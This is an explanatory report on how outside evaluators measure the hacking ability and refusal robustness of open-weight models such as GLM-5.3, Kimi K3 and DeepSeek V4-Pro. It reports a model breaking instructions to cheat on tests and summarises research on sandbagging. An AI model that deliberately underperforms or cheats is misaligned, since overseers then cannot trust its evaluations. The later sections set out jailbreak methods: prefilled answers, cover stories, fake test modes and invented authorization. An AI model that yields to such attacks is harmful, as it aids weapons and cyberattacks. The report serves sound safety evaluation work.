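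GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points and scored on only 9 tasks, while GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points and scored on 37. Taken at face value, this meant Z.ai's new model was much worse at hacking than the one it replaced.

The institute then examined the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had called the grading tool only 19 times in total, and never in 32 of the 41 tasks. Any exploit it wrote in those 32 tasks would have scored nothing, because it submitted none. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 per cent of exchanges.

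The institute changed three harness settings at once: whether the harness sent earlier reasoning back to the model, whether it included the reasoning it received in the running record of the task, and whether it explicitly requested reasoning mode. The institute then retested both models. Calls to the grading tool rose to 181, and no task went ungraded.

| | First settings | Corrected settings |
|---|---|---|
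| GLM-5.3, average out of 16 | 0.61 | 8.34 |
| GLM-5.2, average out of 16 | 2.80 | 3.37 |

GLM-5.3 now outscored the closed model Claude Opus 4.8, which had averaged 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the test's highest tier, which means taking control of what the program runs next, on 8 of the 41 flaws, compared with none for GLM-5.2. The corrected average was also close to the average of about 8.70 that Z.ai had published.

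The institute hasn't established how much each of the three changes contributed. Based on Z.ai's documentation, missing reasoning is a plausible cause, since a model that keeps losing its plan may never submit its work. But the model may also have done little reasoning in the first place because the harness hadn't requested it. To find out, the institute could run the test three more times, undoing one change each time. It estimated the usage fees for GLM-5.3's 41 tasks at $679, so the extra runs would cost about $2,000.

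GLM-5.2's results are in some ways more worrying than GLM-5.3's. Its average rose by a fifth with the corrected settings, so the same fault may have lowered the score of 2.80 that the institute had published on 2 October. The rise could also be luck, since the model had one attempt at each flaw. The published score had not looked suspicious. The institute investigated GLM-5.3 because its score was implausibly low, and it might not have noticed a fault that cut the score from 8 points to 6.

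The case also shows why a harness that works with one model may not work with the next. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to later training. Even so, settings that reduced GLM-5.2's performance only slightly, if at all, almost completely disabled GLM-5.3.

### Recognizing a broken set-up

The most obvious warning sign of a setup problem is a score far below the predecessor's, but that appears only after the full test. The transcripts can show a problem much sooner. Evaluators should look for empty responses, answers that stop in mid-sentence, tool requests that got no reply, and tasks the model left without submitting anything. They should also check that reasoning appears where they expect it. If two reasoning levels produce identical scores and answers of similar length, the software may be treating them as the same level.

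A short trial run would have exposed the Japanese institute's problem. GLM-5.3 called the grading tool in only 9 of the 41 tasks, so the chance of it calling the tool in all three of three randomly chosen tasks was (9/41) × (8/40) × (7/39), or less than 1 per cent. Three tasks would cost about $50 at the corrected run's average cost per task.

None of these signs proves that the set-up is at fault. A model that doesn't call a grading tool might have run out of approaches to try, or it might have declined the task. To check, the evaluator can change the suspect setting and run the same tasks again. If the model then submits working code, the evaluator has found an error in the set-up. If it still doesn't, the evaluator has slightly more reason to believe the low score.

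Evaluators look harder for mistakes when a score is surprisingly low, but a score can also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke instructions and cheated to get some correct answers in tests by the company Irregular. Z.ai takes precautions against this in its own tests. For one hacking benchmark, it removed records of past code changes and limited which websites the model could reach. Outside evaluators should therefore read the transcripts of successes as well as failures.

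### Using the developer's scores as a check

If the developer has published a score, an outsider can try to reproduce it before running new tests. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, reproducing Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It wanted to rule out errors in its setup and to confirm that the 8-bit version had not lost much ability.

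The check works even if the developer's score exaggerates the model's ability. If a model has memorized some of the questions, an outsider with the same weights and settings should still get the same score. The match is evidence that the set-up is right, though not that the model is good at science.

But a match rules out only faults that would have changed that score noticeably. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond result was 91.4 per cent, with a standard error of 2 points, so a loss of a point or two from rounding could easily have gone unnoticed. If Z.ai had also used the 8-bit version for its published scores, the match would show that CAISI's copy worked like Z.ai's, but not how either compared with the 16-bit version. To measure that, CAISI would have had to run both versions on the same questions.

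The choice of which benchmark to reproduce matters even more, because GPQA-Diamond and AIME both consist of separate questions. A harness that lost the model's reasoning between steps could reproduce both scores and still fail at a long hacking task. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendation to preserve reasoning, so there is no particular reason to suspect this fault in its results. Still, an evaluator who plans to test hacking should reproduce at least one score from a task with many steps and tools. CAISI found no hacking scores from Z.ai for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai published an ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent, but the Japanese institute's first result was equivalent to 3.8 per cent.

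A published score is much more useful when the developer also gives the settings behind it. The *GLM-5.3* page lists the harness, the reasoning level, the limit on answer length and the degree of randomness for its ExploitBench run. Some of these settings differ between benchmarks, so an outsider can't assume that the settings for one test apply to the next. If the developer publishes only the score, a failure to match it could be due to the outsider's mistake or an undisclosed difference in method.

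When the developer has published no scores, an evaluator can combine several weaker checks instead. One is to send the same questions to the developer's hosted service and to the downloaded copy, using harmless questions so that a filter doesn't interfere. If the hosted version does clearly better, the evaluator should suspect the local set-up first, although the developer might be serving different weights.

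Another check is to run a familiar model through the same harness and see whether it gets its usual score. This can reveal a faulty task or grader, but it won't catch a setting that affects only the new model. The Japanese institute had in effect already done this with GLM-5.2, which got a believable score on the same settings that severely impaired GLM-5.3. Evaluators can also submit a known correct solution to the grader by hand, and give the new model a very easy task that requires every tool. If a model that writes complex software can't open a file and submit its contents, the harness is probably broken.

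Evaluators who host the model themselves can also inspect the exact text it receives at each step. They can see whether the markers match the template, whether the system prompt is there, and whether the reasoning from step 4 is still present at step 5. They don't need a published score or the developer's cooperation to do this. Before the first task had finished, this check would have shown whether the Japanese institute's harness was dropping GLM-5.3's reasoning.

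## Measuring the most the model can do

A model can run exactly as its developer intended and still score well below what a determined user could get out of it. Evaluators call this shortfall the elicitation gap, and the work of narrowing it elicitation. Suppose a model breaks into 20 per cent of practice machines in a test, but a criminal with better tools and more patience could use the same weights to break into 50 per cent. The elicitation gap is 30 percentage points, and the evaluator knows only about the 20 per cent.

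Barnett and Thiergart treat test results as only a lower bound because of this gap. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) adds that a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Evaluators can't measure the gap without knowing the model's true limit, but they can narrow it through elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training a model with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

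METR (2024) recommended that evaluators fix failures with an easy remedy, such as refusals or a bug that cuts off the instructions, wherever they appear, even in the final test. Other failures, such as a model's misunderstanding of a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce these on a set of practice tasks, then accept whatever failures remain on a separate set. Without the separate set, they could keep adjusting the tools until they suited only a few particular tasks. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

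### Tools, budgets and repeated attempts

A model that can only write text cannot test whether its code works. METR's minimum is therefore a command line, room to reason step by step, and some way to keep track of a long task. The part of the harness that organizes the model's work, often called a scaffold, can also have the model write several answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticize each other. Project Naptime greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score by making changes like these.

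Models also need enough time, which evaluators usually measure in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with much larger token budgets than usual. When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about another 8 per cent of AISI's hacking tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. The longer attempts cost only about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60.

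The success rate rose by about the same amount each time AISI doubled the budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for attacks on simulated networks, with no sign of a plateau. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

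Extra tokens help less when a model cannot check its own work. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers to the same task repeatedly. In half the runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Feedback on correctness helped most on a set of software problems and a set of expert-level exam questions.

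Evaluators should give the model the same feedback that a real attacker would have. A hacker who runs an exploit can usually see at once whether it worked. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might not discover a mistake for weeks, so a test that immediately corrects every wrong answer would make the model look more useful to that person than it is.

An attacker can also simply try again. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

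1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten (p = 0.1), the probability that ten attempts (k = 10) all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 65 per cent, and it passes 95 per cent after 29 attempts.

Some open-weight models are cheap to run repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that one 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network costs roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Ten attempts would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A single-attempt score for a cheap model can therefore understate what an attacker with little money could do with it, because they could afford to try many times.

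The formula can overstate a model's success when evaluators apply it to an average. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a test 20 per cent of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 10 per cent, from which the formula predicts that it would solve about 65 per cent of the tasks if given ten attempts at each. It would actually solve about 45 per cent, because repetition doesn't help with the tasks it never solves. Evaluators have to repeat individual tasks to see how success varies between them. Repetition also helps an attacker less against a real target, where each failed attempt may alert the owner.

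### Removing refusals and training on the task

A model that refuses a hacking task scores the same as one that tries and fails. METR classes refusals as failures that evaluators should fix, since a small amount of training usually removes them. For a closed model, evaluators need the developer's help to remove refusals. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with leading American models, for example, they tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Evaluators of an open-weight model can remove refusals themselves, but they should then test the altered copy on harmless tasks too, because careless training can make a model worse at everything.

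Evaluators can also train the model on the task it failed. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples of good work to imitate. In reinforcement learning, they let it try the task and reward it for success, which requires only a way to recognize a good answer. Either method may reveal an ability that prompting missed or teach the model a new one. For an open-weight release, evaluators should count the ability in either case, provided the attacker in the safety claim could afford the same training.

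### Abilities that a model hides

A model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to score low on tests of dangerous abilities, much as Volkswagen designed cars to hide their emissions from inspectors. A model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it. Researchers have built models with hidden abilities to study whether testers could recover them.

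In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information.

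The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below its true level no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning worked only if the locked model sometimes did well by chance, since otherwise there was nothing to reward. It did poorly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating one that could hardly do mathematics. The need for good examples is a problem for testing very capable models, because people may be unable to write them for tasks the model does better than they do.

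*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several ways to recover hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could work in this comparison, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction, failed.

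Le and colleagues think steering failed because it did not move the activations to the right place. They recorded a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, and found the direction along which the two differed. In one model, the value along this direction was −28 when the model underperformed and +68 when it answered honestly. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached about +31, then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero therefore recovered only 26 per cent of the lost accuracy, while setting it to +68 recovered nearly all of it. Across eleven locked models, this method recovered between 94 and 101 per cent.

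The method needs no correct answers and no retraining, but the evaluator needs examples of the model's honest behaviour for comparison. Researchers can get these easily in an experiment where they know the password, but they are harder to get from a stranger's model. The direction also depended on how the researchers had made the model underperform, so a direction found for one kind of sandbagging did not work on another. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that edits like these require access to the weights, and that anyone with the weights can already use fine-tuning.

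Researchers have had less success telling whether a model is sandbagging at all. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a blue team had to identify those two. In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, but classified only one model correctly. It judged all three honest models to be sandbagging and declared only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit for release.

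Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate the mistakes of a real, weaker model. The blue team also distrusted an honest model called Yew because it performed worse than they expected for its size. The red team had made Yew by padding a small model with extra layers that did nothing. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a large open-weight model that is simply not very good.

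In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. It fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct example from a test, and Cedar's performance rose so much that the team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, the other sandbagging model, but the researchers later found that it would have worked. Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of the hidden ability, so a model that fails after evaluators remove its refusals may still be sandbagging.

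Some of the honest models also improved after training on one example, so improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The blue team classified only two of the five models correctly. This uncertainty matters more to a company deciding whether to trust the model with its own work than to someone judging the risk of an open-weight release. If training on one example greatly improves the model's hacking, an attacker can do the same training, whether or not the model was sandbagging before.

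These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a trained-in password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own. Their two sandbagging models also came from the same base model. Other detection methods are no more dependable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that detectors trained on activations vary between models and struggle with unfamiliar types of deception. *What Lies Beyond Perception* predicts that adding random noise to the weights should make a model reveal a concealed ability, but noise failed on all eleven locked models that Le and colleagues tested.

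Open weights give outsiders access to most of these techniques, as the table shows.

| Technique | Access the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Better tools, larger budgets, repeated attempts | Any service that runs the model |
| Removing external filters | The host's cooperation, or the weights |
| Training away refusals, or training on the task | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model for customers |
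| Reading or editing activations, adding noise to the weights | The weights |

### The assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, covered only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, but used a wider range of tasks for other models.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

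The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In one attempt, it completed the whole attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

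UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The single completed attack supports this, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

The failures are harder to interpret, because a model with some ability can still fail by bad luck. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of success rates reasonably compatible with a result. The intervals below use the exact binomial method, which treats each attempt as an independent trial with the same chance of success.

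| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution, 0 of 41 flaws | 0% | 0% to 8.6% |
| Complete network attack, 1 of 10 attempts | 10% | 0.25% to 44.5% |

For zero successes, the upper limit is the rate at which 41 failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/41) ≈ 0.086

The ExploitBench result therefore rules out a success rate anywhere near the 49 per cent that the leading models averaged, at least with the same tools and budget. A rate of 5 per cent is still possible, because a model with that rate would have a 12 per cent chance of failing on all 41 flaws. If the true rate were at the top of the interval for every flaw, an attacker who made ten attempts at one flaw would have a 59 per cent chance of success.

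The interval for the network attack is so wide that Kimi K3 might complete the attack once in several hundred attempts or more than four times in ten. Two leading closed models completed it in 6 and 7 of their ten attempts, which suggests that they are more reliable, but the interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 26 to 88 per cent and overlaps with Kimi K3's. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 lagged, because it reflects the progress made in all ten attempts, not only whether each one finished.

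Both intervals account only for chance. They would be just as narrow if the harness had a fault like the one that hid GLM-5.3's ability from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The published assessment also doesn't describe any attempt to train Kimi K3 on the tasks. The result of 0 out of 41 is good evidence about the hosted model as the two institutes ran it in July, but weak evidence about what a skilled team could do with the weights after a month of fine-tuning.

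### When a score is too high

Irregular's tests of two successive Z.ai models show how a test can underestimate or overestimate a model. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks with many dependent steps. It often completed the early stages but failed to build on them. Pogorelec reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. It moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data, and it refused none of the tasks. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model.

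Completing a scenario once shows that the model can do it, but not how reliably. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular. The tests were not identical, so comparing the results gives only a rough idea of how far behind GLM-5.3 was.

A different test by Irregular may have made GLM-5.3 look more capable than it was. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. It found that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed code from memory, which contributed to about 80 per cent of the successes it reviewed. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one. That is much easier than finding a flaw nobody has noticed, because then there is no corrected version to remember.

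Subtracting 80 per cent from the model's score would be wrong, because the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue in some runs but only supported a conclusion it had already reached in others. Irregular could measure how much memory helped by planting similar flaws in private programs the model had never seen and comparing the success rates. Cutting off internet access would not help, because the code is already in the model's weights.

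Telling the model not to use its memory is unreliable too. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorized code, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers.

A memorized result can still be relevant to risk. If a model has memorized a working exploit for an old flaw, a criminal can use it against anyone who has not installed the security update. But this does not show that the model could write an exploit for a new flaw. METR advises evaluators to collect specific evidence before they exclude a high score as memorized, such as the model quoting a published solution word for word, or writing a finished program at once when a person would have needed several rounds of testing.

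Training a model on the task can inflate its score in a similar way. Taylor and colleagues trained models on one winning game of noughts and crosses, and most of them then won or drew nearly every game. Their opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves they had seen. Training on one hacking exercise also raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, although its password had raised it by only 13. Part of the rise probably came from new skill, or from learning how to handle that kind of exercise. Evaluators should test on tasks different enough from the training tasks that memorized answers can't help.

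Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability by trying many set-ups and reporting the best score. If they run ten equally good scaffolds on a range of tasks, the scores will vary by chance, so the highest will tend to be too high. METR recommends using the best-performing version of a model or scaffold, which is sensible as long as the evaluator chooses it on the practice tasks and then runs it afresh on the final ones.

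### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator can always try another prompt, a larger budget or another week of fine-tuning. Stopping is easier to justify when the safety claim describes a particular attacker. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests comparing the testers' labour and skill with those of the attackers they stand in for. It argues that a hundred full-time professional testers would probably outmatch all the lone terrorists likely to try a model. By the same reasoning, if experienced hackers spend $3,000 over a month and fail, that is a fairly good reason to believe that a programmer with $1,000 and the same amount of time would fail too.

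The evaluator should also check whether more effort is still producing better results. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether the model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows. If the model is still solving new tasks at the largest budget, the evaluator has stopped too early to find the model's limit.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at very small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good one for modelling a criminal who wants to make money, but it may be too low for modelling a government that needs to break into one particular system and doesn't much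 care what it costs.

Flat results can still mislead, since a model may stop improving because its tools are poor or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Before stopping, the evaluator should therefore check the set-up and try training the model on similar tasks. METR also suggests that evaluators declare they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that another team then try to beat it. The second team's attempt is a more convincing check than the declaration, because the first team may have overlooked an easy improvement.

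None of this can show what people will be able to do with the weights in two years. Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep publishing better ways to train and equip old models. Evaluators can add a safety margin to allow for this. METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how much a modest amount of extra elicitation might improve performance. But a margin based on models from 2023 is a poor guide to current ones, particularly since AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets. Evaluators should date their conclusions and repeat the tests when methods improve.

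Outsiders are in some ways less able than the developer to measure the most a model can do. The developer knows which prompts and tools the model trained with, usually has more computing power, and can check whether the training data contains the test answers. METR expected developers to have much better agents than the basic ones it published. Fine-tuning a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is also expensive, so a university may be legally allowed to try every method in the table above but able to afford only the first row.

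However, developers may not try as hard as they could, because a high score on a dangerous task may be bad for business. OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss was an exception among open-weight releases. Outsiders also vary in their skills and ideas, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a third party with a better harness or more computing power can exceed the developer's result. One such result is enough to show that the developer's estimate was too low.

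Outside evaluators have often tested models less thoroughly than open weights allow. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledged that its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably underestimated both models slightly, because it had not tried to tailor its methods to them. The institute had the budget and skilled staff to do more, and a determined attacker might do more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability describes only a testing configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited that capability. Outsiders who publish their tools, token budgets, numbers of attempts and training methods let others see what they left untried.

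## Testing refusals with jailbreaks, and whether jailbreaks transfer between models

An attacker can look for a jailbreak instead of changing a model's weights. Evaluators test a model's resistance by sending it harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack produces an answer that a grader counts as compliant.

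### Running the test

Testers begin with direct requests, which don't use a jailbreak, as a baseline for measuring the effect of each attack. The requests have to be plainly harmful, since explaining how a firewall works isn't a safety failure. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests for its assessment of GLM-5.2, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. Testers should also send harmless requests on the same subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

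The next step is to try public jailbreaks, which someone with no skill can copy from social media. CAISI tried 30 and reported the results of the one that worked best on each model. Some of the best attack's measured success is probably luck, as with the best of many scaffolds. CAISI avoided this problem in a separate test of hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. It chose the best attack using one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success on another.

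Testers then read the model's refusals, change their attack and try again, as a real attacker would. They might invent a cover story, claim special authority, or spread the request over a conversation that starts innocently. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) compared single messages with conversations on eight open-weight models for Cisco, a technology company that sells protection against such attacks. Single messages succeeded 13 per cent of the time on average and conversations 64 per cent. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the rate rose from 6 to 40 per cent. The paper warns that a rerun may give different figures, but conversations worked better on all eight models.

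Another attack, called prefilling, is especially easy with open weights. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the request and on everything in the answer so far. Refusal training makes a refusal very likely at the start of an answer to a harmful request. But someone who runs the model can write the start of the answer for it, so that it opens with agreement, and let the model continue. If x is the request and the attacker fixes the first k tokens as ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the model chooses its next token from

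P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

instead of choosing its first token from P(y₁ | x). After an opening that already agrees to help, a refusal is much less likely.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 50 open-weight models from six developers. It used five versions of each opening for each of 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On six large recent models, the best single kind of opening usually succeeded on between 74 and more than 90 per cent of requests. An attacker who could try every opening would have succeeded on nearly all requests for most models, and on 75 per cent for the most resistant of the six, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones. The attack took little skill to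 prepare, because most of the openings came from a copy of Google's Gemma 3 that someone else had already modified to remove its refusals.

Trying every opening means making 115 attempts at each request, so some would succeed by chance. A model that complied with a direct request 1 per cent of the time would have about a 69 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹¹⁵) of complying at least once in 115 independent attempts. The researchers therefore also sent each request 115 times without an opening. One version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of requests this way, which means much of its failure under the full attack was not due to prefilling. Evaluators should send each direct request as many times as they try the attack.

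### Grading the answers

A jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nonsense. Some graders only search for stock refusal phrases and would count such an answer as a successful jailbreak. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, warn against these graders because jailbreaks can make a model considerably less capable. A grader should therefore judge whether the model complied and, separately, whether its answer would help somebody do harm.

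CAISI measured the share of answers that fully complied with the request and how many of the relevant keywords on a question-specific list each answer contained. Keywords show whether an answer is specific, but not whether it is right. CAISI notes that its biology test does not assess accuracy, so a detailed answer full of mistakes could still score high. To support a claim about what an attacker could accomplish, experts would have to check the answers, or testers could apply the same jailbreak to harmless questions of similar difficulty and see whether the model still gets them right.

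Struppek and colleagues set a stricter standard for success in their prefilling study. They counted an answer only if two AI graders both judged it harmful and one rated its usefulness to the attacker at least 4 out of 5. The graders did not see the opening the attacker supplied, so they could not credit the attacker's words to the model. Requiring agreement makes the reported success rate conservative. Graders can disagree about the same answer, so testers should also read a sample themselves.

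Third parties should collect several answers to each prompt, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. Angell and colleagues collected ten, scored each from 0 to 1, and recorded both the average and the highest score. A jailbreak that produced one fully harmful answer and nine refusals would average 0.1 but have a highest score of 1. The average shows how reliably the jailbreak works, while the highest score is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying would get.

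A low jailbreak success rate can also reflect a model's lack of ability. In the Cisco tests, Google's Gemma 3 1B best resisted conversational attacks, which succeeded only 26 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues credit Google's attention to safety. But Gemma was by far the smallest model tested, and may sometimes have been unable to write an answer that the grader would count as harmful. Testing a copy of Gemma with its refusals removed would help distinguish the two explanations.

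### Models that refused almost every direct request

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published in May 2026 by the non-profit FAR.AI, tested whether DeepSeek V4-Pro would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but each of three attacks succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of requests in every domain.

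| Attack | Overall success | Attacker's time | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that imitates a developer's test mode | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Invented user with special authorization | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Prefilled answer containing a fake safety check | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | The user's message, the system prompt and the start of the answer |

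The attack that took the least effort worked at least as well as the others. Someone had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it wasn't just agreeing to help and then giving useless answers.

FAR.AI ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's hosted service, so an attacker would not have needed to download anything. DeepSeek can still block the public jailbreak on that service, but not on downloaded copies.

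Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro showed a similar weakness six months later. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that it complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests. When they started its answers with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 per cent. An evaluator who tested only direct requests would have reported that both models were almost perfectly safe.

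Researchers at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, tested GLM-5.3 in simulated scenarios. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that attackers could bypass its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, breaks this range down by method, with 50 trials of each. Telling the model it was in a red-team exercise worked 64 per cent of the time. Writing the start of its reasoning, as if it had already decided to go ahead, worked 92 per cent of the time. The 100 per cent figure came from a copy whose weights the researchers had edited, so the range for jailbreaks alone is 64 to 92 per cent.

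With 50 trials each, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 49 to 77 per cent for the cover story and from 81 to 98 per cent for the prefilled reasoning. Prefilling therefore very probably worked better, though neither rate is precise.

Fasano and colleagues add that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. According to Vonk, however, Fasano's team could try only one of the three, the cover story, on Claude, because Anthropic's service doesn't let users write the start of the model's reasoning and the public doesn't have the weights. Claude was better protected against all three methods, but the protection against two of them came from restricted access, so the comparison can't show whether Claude's training would have resisted those two.

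### Why GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak

By contrast, in CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, published in July 2026, the model refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of its 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make the answers less detailed, so an attacker who used one might have gotten worse help than one who asked directly.

The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference from the FAR.AI results. CAISI's safeguard tests attacked GLM-5.2 only through prompts, using public jailbreaks and none written for the model. CAISI called its results a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model, because it had not tested copies with their refusals removed. Thirty failures by public jailbreaks show that the model resists attacks an unskilled attacker could copy, but they are weaker evidence about an attacker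 who spends an afternoon adapting a jailbreak. The tests also used only 30 requests, so each answer changes the compliance rate by more than 3 percentage points.

Refusals also varied by subject. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. An evaluator who generalised from hacking tests alone would have overstated how often the model refuses.

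CAISI found a bigger weakness when it gave GLM-5.2 tasks instead of questions. Even without a jailbreak, GLM-5.2 never refused to work on exploits for 10 of ExploitBench's browser flaws, although each task allowed up to 300 messages. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported the same weakness in Kimi K3.

This is probably because the tasks do not mention a malicious purpose. Security researchers build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. But a criminal can also leave out the purpose. The lack of a stated purpose may also explain why DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused hacking tasks when the UK AI Security Institute tested it, although it refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test. A refusal test that contains only openly malicious questions measures how well a model recognizes people who state their intentions.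 Evaluators should also include tasks worded as a careful attacker would word them, and say whether refusing those tasks would hinder legitimate work.

### Transfer between versions and model families

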